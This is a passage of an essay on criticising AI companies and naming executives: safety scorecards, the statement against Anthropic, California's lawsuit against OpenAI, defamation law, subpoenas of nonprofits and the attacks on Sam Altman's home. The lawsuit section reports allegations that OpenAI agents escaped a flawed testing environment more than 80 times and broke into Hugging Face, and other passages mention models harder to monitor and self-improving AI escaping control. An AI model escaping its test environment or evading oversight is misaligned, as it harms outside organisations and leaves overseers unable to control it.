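A scorecard applies the same test to every company at once, so none of them can object that it was singled out. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. The promise to report publicly on AI systems became seven questions, including whether a company reports its models' limitations and its safety evaluations. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

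OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The top six companies all scored at least 60 percent and were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Companies did worst on the three questions about their promise to protect their model weights, where the average was 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on these questions, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points.

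A company that scored zero may still protect its weights. Wang and colleagues point out that only the reporting commitment included a promise to publish information, and that security concerns may keep a company from describing its defenses. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers ignored leaks and news reports. For example, the news that OpenAI had given its long-term safety team less computing power than it was due could not lower the company's score.

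Companies can therefore raise their scores easily. If all questions count equally, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a company that already limits who can reach its model weights could gain that much by publishing a page about those limits. Publishing the page would inform outsiders without making the weights any safer.

No company appears to have said it changed a practice because of its grade in this study or in the Future of Life Institute's index. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their results can't show improvement. They recommend that companies report, for example after six months, on what they have done to keep a new commitment. Such reports would help outsiders judge whether the companies had changed anything or had only promised what they were already doing.

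The institute repeats its index, so researchers can compare companies' practices before and after an edition, but companies had other reasons to improve between editions. xAI and Meta, for instance, published fuller safety documents as new laws took effect. A better test would compare practices the index covers with similar ones it leaves out. If companies improved only on the graded practices, and no law explained the difference, the grades would be a likely reason.

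### Bad press as an argument inside companies

Criticism of one company may do more good at another. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked 16 people from 13 companies what had persuaded their current or former employers to put more effort into responsible AI. The study defined responsible AI broadly as fairness, ethics and the avoidance of bias. Ten of the participants were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products.

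All 16 mentioned the fear of bad press. Six said a ready list of other companies' public failures was useful, and one of them called pointing to such failures "the most effective thing". Another used these examples to win support from colleagues, since they show that things can go wrong even when a team thinks it is in control.

This is a reason to attribute a lapse to a company rather than an executive. An engineer at Google who wants more time for testing can cite a competitor that released a model without a safety report. If the story is that Elon Musk is reckless, the engineer's colleagues can reply that Musk doesn't run Google. The interviewers did not compare the two kinds of story, so this is only an inference from what the participants found useful.

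Bad press also had drawbacks. One participant's company kept quiet about its work on responsible AI because any announcement might attract criticism. An AI developer criticized for a thin safety report might likewise publish even less next time, where the law allowed it. Good press did little to motivate companies, although one organization felt it had to live up to an ethics award. A high grade might occasionally have the same effect.

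Another participant said that press coverage makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak suit can expose embarrassing documents once the plaintiff's lawyers can demand them. Musk later lost his case against OpenAI, but it made public Mira Murati's memo about chaos at the company.

The interviews show how bad press can help but don't measure how often it does. The researchers set out to learn from past successes and recruited partly through their own contacts, so people whose arguments failed are probably underrepresented. Many participants worked in fields such as finance and entertainment. The interviews took place in the summer of 2023, when companies were rushing to adopt generative AI, and one participant said the rush had made more people aware of the risks but had given the business side even more momentum. None of the 16 participants mentioned activism, although campaigners sometimes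 supply reporters with stories.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build such systems first while warning that they could escape human control.

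Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three charges that the center made in its announcement:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy (its safety framework) by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) gives evidence for the first charge. According to the institute, Anthropic disclosed in its filing for the listing that Claude writes more than 90 percent of its own code, and told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. These disclosures make it hard to argue that self-improvement is a distant possibility that the company merely studies.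 They don't prove that Anthropic was boasting, since a company selling shares has to tell buyers about such things.

Leaders of AI companies usually defend themselves by arguing that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, answered this defense the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). He was unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it worse, but argued that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

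Soares also criticized Dario Amodei by name, accusing him of changing the subject when an interviewer asked in September whether AI could kill all humans. The statement mentions no executive. The two kinds of criticism came out within a day of each other, so if Anthropic changes course, observers will have trouble telling which one worked.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Lawrence Lessig, who had filed the former OpenAI employees' brief. Leaders of PauseAI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. A few signatories have interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and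 now runs another company, River AI.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". A broad charge against a company makes such a coalition possible, because people can sign for different reasons. It also leaves the company unsure what would satisfy them. PauseAI would welcome a halt to Anthropic's research, but Verdon presumably would not.

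The signatories urge readers to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but don't ask the company to do anything specific. The Future of Life Institute quotes a version with a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence", which is not in the published text. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, made a clearer demand of his own, that Anthropic immediately stop its drive toward self-improving AI and push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. That would require about as large a sacrifice from the company as what the hunger strikers wanted. Restoring the pause commitments it dropped in February would be much easier, and anyone could check the new text.

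The statement may seem to conflict with the institute's own index, which ranked Anthropic among the three best developers earlier in 2026. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, now calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on self-improvement. Both judgments could be right, because a company can have better safety practices than its competitors and still pursue the most dangerous research. But Anthropic can cite the ranking in its defense.

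Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the statement. It did respond to a similar attack in September, when a departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited the company's tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is less reassuring now that it no longer contains the commitments to pause.

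The stock listing went ahead on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares rose on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The statement did not deter investors, but it came out only a day before trading began, and investors could accept every charge in it and still expect Anthropic to make money. Even if investors had sold their shares, the founders would have kept control.

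Staff, recruits and legislators may matter more than shareholders. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reported on 28 November that Anthropic was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it. That could eventually make it harder to hire from the movement. But the February policy change and Coxon's resignation would explain the loss at least as well as a statement made ten days earlier.

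As of early December, the statement is less than three weeks old, and its effect can't be judged fairly until Anthropic next revises its safety framework, at the earliest. Anthropic has not replied so far, which is level 0 on the response scale.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

Two days before the statement came out, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He made much the same accusation, that a company had promised safety while taking reckless risks, but he could ask a judge to order it to stop.

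In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment". He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI officials allegedly told his office that they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

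Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). This is close to Thompson's standard for officials who plead ignorance, but Bonta applies it to a company, so he doesn't have to show which executive should have seen the danger.

Neither Boone nor Smalley mentions an executive among the defendants. Florida, by contrast, named five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman when it sued over harm to consumers in June (Florida Attorney General, 2026). The two suits might eventually allow a comparison between naming a company and naming its leader, although they concern different harms and neither appears to have reached a judgment.

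Bonta wants OpenAI to give up the profits from its risky practices and return the money that people and organizations lost because of them. He is also asking for an order against unfair practices and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as a violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

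OpenAI replied that it had published two reports on the break-in, strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organizations, and created a framework for finding and disclosing similar behavior. Outsiders can read the reports, so that part of the response is at level 3, but they can't easily check the safeguards.

All these steps came before the suit, so a court order did not cause them. But legal pressure had already begun. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, and House members sent Altman questions on 10 August. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation and a subpoena served on OpenAI at the end of September. A company in that position might publish a detailed report to answer its critics, to prepare for a lawsuit, or because its own researchers wanted to understand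 what had gone wrong.

A coalition of attorneys general had also written to OpenAI before the suit. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition's demands included that OpenAI protect employees who report harmful conduct and stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. OpenAI responded to the incident with reports and safeguards, but its list of steps does not include stopping the tests.

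OpenAI's responses to Congress and to Bonta help to separate the effect of criticism from that of legal force. On 2 September Representative Greg Casar was still complaining that Altman would not give lawmakers the information they had asked for. Bonta's investigators got more, if his account is accurate, because OpenAI told them about the 80 losses of control. But he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and would not disclose every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

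An official with subpoena power may therefore get only part of what he wants, but he can take the dispute to a judge, which a campaign group that gets no answer usually can't do. In the toy model, criticism adds a downside to carrying on with an unsafe test, while a court order forbidding the test would remove most of the benefit, *b*, because OpenAI could no longer use the results without breaking the law.

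### Calls to slow down that accuse nobody

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, accused no one, and some AI executives signed it. There is a serious argument that even such a polite letter can change something when companies fear that slowing down alone would only help their competitors. The invented numbers below show what two companies gain, depending on what each does.

| | B slows down | B carries on |
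|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A carries on | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than both race, since each would get 3 instead of 2. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

If critics name A's chief executive and this reduces A's payoff from carrying on by 3 units, A will slow down. Carrying on would now give A 1 rather than 3 if B slows down, and −1 rather than 0 if B carries on. B still gains by carrying on, so the campaign succeeds in slowing A but puts the less cautious company ahead.

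If critics impose the same penalty on both companies, both slow down. A smaller penalty can also be enough if each company is sure that the other will slow down. With a penalty of 1.5 units each, a company that slows down gets 3 instead of 2.5 if the other does too, but 0 instead of 0.5 if the other doesn't. A letter that both leaders sign could give each company some assurance about the other, and leaders are more likely to sign if it doesn't accuse them of anything. But either company could still lose badly by trusting a competitor that breaks its word.

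After the July letter, Amodei and Altman both made statements in favor of slowing down. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic had already asked AI developers in June, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. The letter therefore can't have created Anthropic's position, although it may have encouraged executives to repeat it.

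Coxon's resignation is another possible influence. On 9 September he announced on X that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction, and the post spread widely. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that within a week, chief executives of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that month that self-improving AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". An insider's resignation may have made it harder for executives to stay silent than a courteous letter had, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

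There is little sign that the companies acted on their words. The best candidate is OpenAI's pause in training, which Casar's August letter mentioned, but outsiders cannot easily check what the company stopped or for how long. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by mid-September. In one issue of their newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks covered the release, concerns that the new model was harder to monitor, and the calls for a slowdown. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and by November Anthropic was telling investors how much of its own development it had handed over to AI.

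The executives may have been sincere despite these decisions, because a leader can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, as either company in the table would. The February change to Anthropic's policy fits this reasoning, since the company dropped its unilateral commitments and later called for a coordinated slowdown. Critics can fairly reply that the new position requires no sacrifice from Anthropic until its competitors agree.

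A call for a slowdown counts as a statement, level 1 on the response scale. To reach level 2, a company would have to write into its safety framework exactly when it would slow down and what it would need to see from its competitors first. It could do that without falling behind its competitors in the meantime. A slowdown that competitors and governments could verify would reach level 3, and none appears to have happened by early December 2026.

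Critics have also quoted the calls in their own campaigns. The Future of Life Institute quoted Amodei's September warning in its November attack on Anthropic, and the letter to the attorneys general had earlier quoted Altman's testimony to Congress.

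## Risks to critics, to the people named and to accuracy

An executive accused by name can sue the critic for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Companies can sue too, so a critic who blames OpenAI rather than its executives can still face a lawsuit. The rules differ between people and companies, and from country to country.

### Defamation law

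The leading American case, *New York Times v. Sullivan*, began with an advertisement that did not name the man who sued over it. In 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. bought a full page in the Times to protest the treatment of civil rights demonstrators in Montgomery, Alabama, and elsewhere. They got some details wrong, including how often the police had arrested King. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, argued that readers would think the criticism was aimed at him, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000.

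The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1964. It held that a public official has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term has little to do with ill will. The justices also found no adequate evidence that the advertisement was about Sullivan. In later cases they extended the rule to public figures and explained that recklessness means publishing despite serious doubts, not merely failing to check.

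Altman is almost certainly a public figure, so if he sued Haworth for saying that he had repeatedly lied to board members, he would have to prove that her claim was false and that she knew it was false or seriously doubted it was true. That would be hard, because the directors who dismissed him had publicly questioned his candor.

Critics have less protection when they name somebody obscure. In most states, a private person suing for defamation only has to show that the critic was careless. The problem of many hands therefore creates a legal risk, because a critic who names the manager who cut the testing instead of the chief executive is accusing someone who could win a lawsuit more easily.

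English law protects critics less than American law does. Defendants who rely on the truth of a statement must prove it, and there is no actual malice rule. Critics can also argue that they gave an honest opinion, or that they reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a person who sues must show serious harm to their reputation, and a company that trades for profit must also show serious financial loss. PauseAI's protesters in London would therefore take less legal risk by accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise than by accusing Hassabis of lying about it.

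Even a hopeless claim can take up months of a critic's time and lead to large legal fees. Lawyers call a suit meant to silence someone a SLAPP, short for strategic lawsuit against public participation. California's law against such suits lets a defendant ask for early dismissal by showing that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a realistic chance of winning. If the plaintiff can't, the judge strikes out the claim and the plaintiff usually pays the defendant's legal fees.

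In March 2024, a federal judge in California applied this law in dismissing a lawsuit by Musk's company X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the network. The judge wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

Most American states have some law against lawsuits meant to silence public criticism, known as SLAPPs, but there is no general federal one. European Union countries had until May 2026 to adopt rules against such suits in cross-border cases. Britain's 2023 provisions cover only speech about economic crime, which leaves out most complaints about AI testing.

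### OpenAI's subpoenas

A law against abusive lawsuits does little to protect a critic who receives a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. Parties to a lawsuit can subpoena outsiders. While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

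Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project learned on 19 August that a man was at his door in Oklahoma with legal papers. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that OpenAI asked about any money from Musk and requested the name of every other donor, with amounts and dates, and every document the group had about OpenAI's governance or structure. Johnston said he didn't mind the question about Musk, and noted that the Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. But the broader request covered confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees.

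Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, helped develop California's AI safety law, SB 53. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, each received a subpoena from OpenAI in early August. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's while he was at dinner with his wife. OpenAI asked for all documents about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. Calvin refused to hand over his private messages and later accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

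Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different account, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #15*. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing who funded it, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. He called subpoenas a routine step and said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents, then negotiate a narrower request. He added that OpenAI had only commented on SB 53, not opposed it, and that the person delivering the papers had phoned Calvin to arrange a time.

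Kwon's explanation fits Encode better than the Midas Project, which Johnston says had no part in the lawsuit. Kwon replied that the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. But agreeing with Musk is weak evidence of taking his money, since anyone who opposed the restructuring agreed with him about it.

Others also thought OpenAI had asked for too much. In August, a judge who had let the company seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy it said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Joshua Achiam, who later testified to Altman's honesty, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. But even thezvi, who is scathing about the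 subpoenas, accepted that it was reasonable to ask Encode about donations from Musk.

The critics kept most of their documents. Under federal rules, someone who objects in writing to a request for documents doesn't have to comply unless the other side gets a court order, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to his objection. Free legal help saved Encode thousands of dollars or more. Every insurer Johnston approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

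Both men kept criticizing OpenAI, but Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, another recipient, complained that the subpoenas had drawn attention away from the restructuring. Calvin had kept quiet about his subpoena until the governor signed SB 53, because he didn't want to distract from the bill.

### Whether naming a person brought the pressure

The recipients' opposition to OpenAI's restructuring explains which groups it subpoenaed better than anything they had said about Altman. Haworth, the director of the Tech Oversight Project, had called Altman a liar in a press release, yet by 20 October 2025 the group had not reported receiving a subpoena. The San Francisco Foundation, which mainly wanted to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets, had received one. This comparison is only suggestive, because a group could have received a subpoena without announcing it.

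Fear can also keep critics quiet before anyone threatens them. Dan Hendrycks said that groups were afraid to sign *The MisAnthropic Statement*. He directs the organization behind the statement, so he had a reason to explain away missing signatures. But the claim is believable, because some early investors in Anthropic also fund AI safety groups, and a researcher who signs may one day want a job at the company. The statement accused only Anthropic, so these worries can arise even when a campaign doesn't name a leader.

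Naming a person mainly adds the risk of a defamation suit. A critic who leaves out the name may still face subpoenas, lost funding and a suit by the company.

### The attacks on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, four days after The New Yorker published its investigation, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's property in San Francisco. According to an FBI agent's *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), he threw it at about 3:37 a.m. at two neighboring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, there.

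Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The local charges are more serious and include two counts of attempted murder (San Francisco District Attorney, *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026).

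The best evidence of a motive is a document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama. Villalobos writes that it discussed the danger of human extinction from AI, advocated killing, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. Moreno-Gama apparently wrote in it that he had killed or tried to kill Altman.

Newsday (2026) reported that Ward blames a mental health crisis and says her client had publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. According to Courthouse News, the judge who kept him in custody accepted that he might be seriously ill but also cited the "lengthy" time he had spent planning. By July, Ward was saying that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the court had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No verdict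 appears to be public. He may have been ill and also had strong beliefs about AI.

No public evidence appears to connect the attack to the New Yorker article, which Villalobos does not mention. In *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, Maxwell (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel two days before 8 April, which was the day the article came out. He could have read it there, but he had probably decided to travel before it appeared. Police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the hotel on his behalf and might have helped him.

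Two days after the firebombing, gunfire from a car hit Altman's home. Police arrested two people and seized three guns, but Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, wrote that it was unclear whether the suspects had deliberately targeted the house. Police did not mention Altman or suggest a motive in their press release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026). There is not yet enough evidence to count the shooting as an attack on an AI executive.

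### What people said about the attacks

Altman himself suggested a possible link between the attack and the press. In a blog post that Friday, he shared a family photo in the hope of discouraging the next attacker. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* quotes him as writing "Words have power too" and then mentioning an "incendiary article about me". The NonZero Newsletter interpreted the post as suggesting that one kind of attack had led to the other. Altman later regretted some of his wording.

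Altman called the fear of AI justified and invited good-faith debate, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", Fortune (2026) reported. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also urged the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Platformer responded that Altman and other AI chief executives had themselves spent a decade describing AI in existential terms.

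### Whether personal blame adds to the danger

Personal blame can be dangerous even if critics didn't cause the April attack. When critics say that one man is endangering humanity, they give anyone looking for an enemy a specific target who, unlike a company, has a home and family. Critics can't choose who reads them, and even a small increase in the chance of a killing is a lot to risk for a better safety report.

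The risk of violence against a named executive presumably depends on what the critic says. Few people would turn violent over a complaint that he published a system card three weeks late. A claim that he is personally leading humanity to extinction is more inflammatory, and probably less accurate, because his competitors would keep developing AI without him.

But if threats made it wrong to criticize executives by name, the people with the most power over a dangerous technology would become the hardest to question. One violent person could silence thousands of peaceful critics, and a company could answer any awkward question by citing what it spends on security. Silence might not protect anyone either, because Altman is famous regardless of his critics and a person terrified of extinction can easily find out who runs the AI companies.

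Critics can lower the risk without removing the name or weakening their complaint about safety. They can leave out home addresses and relatives, protest at offices, and say which peaceful step would satisfy them. PauseAI did most of this in 2025, when it protested outside a Google DeepMind office and asked for information that the company could publish.

### When a leader leaves and the practice stays

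Blaming an individual can also mislead people about what needs to change. A scapegoat takes the blame for something that other people or the organization's rules also caused. The scapegoat may be partly guilty, but the public treats the scapegoat's departure as the remedy and stops asking about the other causes.

Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Replacing him did not make Boeing reliably safe. In January 2024, a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. This doesn't prove that nothing had changed, because the later accident was a factory error, while the crashes involved flight-control software.

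The scapegoat may also be someone junior. A company under pressure can dismiss the head of a testing team, even if that person asked for more time and an executive refused. If the public decides that the trouble with AI is Musk's personality, similar lapses at a company with a more polite leader may get less attention than they deserve.

Dismissing every personal accusation as scapegoating is the opposite mistake. If a chief executive hid a failed test from the board, the directors have good reason to remove him, even if competitors cut the same corners. If another person in the same job would probably have done the same thing, the critic should at least ask for a change in the job's incentives or rules as well.

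### A disputed account of Anthropic's founders

A long essay that a critic posted online in 2025 shows how hard it is to assign blame accurately. The critic argued that Dario Amodei and the people around him, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, had sped up dangerous AI while presenting themselves as cautious.

Some of the evidence ties named people to particular work. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. Four of Anthropic's seven founders helped write a January 2020 paper on how language models improve as they get larger. The critic thinks this paper encouraged competitors to build bigger models.

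The next step in the argument is much less certain. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and holds Amodei's group responsible for removing most of the obstacles. Google had invented the underlying technology and was holding back, which supports this view. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the group had refused. One reader objected that if everyone worried about AI stayed away from the work, less worried people would do it.

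The critic also repeatedly refers to "Dario's circle". The phrase makes it easy to blame Amodei for what others did, because different people led the research papers, lobbying, investments and military contracts that the essay covers.

Readers challenged several of the facts:

| Point in the essay | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried was among the investors who got Anthropic started | An early investor said he bought his $500 million of non-voting shares later | The critic now gives the later date |
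| The trust that oversees Anthropic was short of trustees | It had four, and five was the maximum | The critic added the number but still objected to their lack of safety expertise |
| A careers organization was still recommending Anthropic to engineers | It listed only jobs loosely related to safety | The critic added a note |
| Anthropic had led people to expect that it would not push AI capabilities forward | Some employees reportedly said this had been a priority, never a commitment | Unresolved |

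The first three corrections don't refute the main argument, though they give readers a reason to check the rest. The fourth matters more because if Anthropic never made the promise, it can't have broken it, and the critic would have to show that the company owed the public such restraint anyway.

An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 wrote that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that two of its sources were unreliable about the company. The employee cited private information but had no time for a detailed reply. The employee's inside knowledge is a reason to treat the essay with caution, but the comment is weak evidence against any particular claim, because readers can't tell which claims the employee meant or check the private information.

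The critic was most speculative about motives, suggesting that Anthropic prefers to campaign on risks it can address without giving up much, and admitted to having limited confidence in this explanation. A reader who repeats the charge without that admission would be accusing Amodei of something the critic only guessed about several people.

### What fair naming requires

A critic needs evidence that the person did what the accusation says. Altman's signature on OpenAI's incorporation papers, for example, is evidence that he approved them, but not that he lied about them. A critic who says he ignored a warning needs the warning itself and some sign that he received it.

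The critic should also send the person the specific allegations before publication, allow a reasonable time for a reply, and publish the substance of that reply. This can catch mistakes and solve the problem early. Meta removed the worst passages from its chatbot rules after Reuters asked about them. In England, asking for comment can also help a critic show that publication was reasonable. But a company may use the warning to look for the source of a leak, so the critic may have to withhold details that would identify an employee.

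The critic should ask for something specific that the person has the power to do, such as publishing a missing report by a certain date, rather than asking them to become trustworthy. A demand for resignation is also specific, but it makes sense only if the evidence shows that the leader is unfit for the job, because otherwise it invites scapegoating.

Piper's second article on OpenAI's exit agreements came close to meeting all three conditions. She had Altman's signature, she asked the company about it before publishing, and releasing former staff from their contracts was an obvious remedy. The essay on Anthropic did less well. It had good evidence for some people's roles, but the replies came after publication, and the critic made no specific request of Amodei, ending instead by asking how the safety community could hold leaders accountable.

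These conditions could benefit secretive companies, because a company that hides who makes its decisions also hides the evidence a critic needs. But a critic without that evidence can still write to the chief executive and ask who approved a release, what the tests had found, and when the company will publish the answer. Answering such questions is part of the chief executive's job, and a critic can ask them without accusing anyone of lying.
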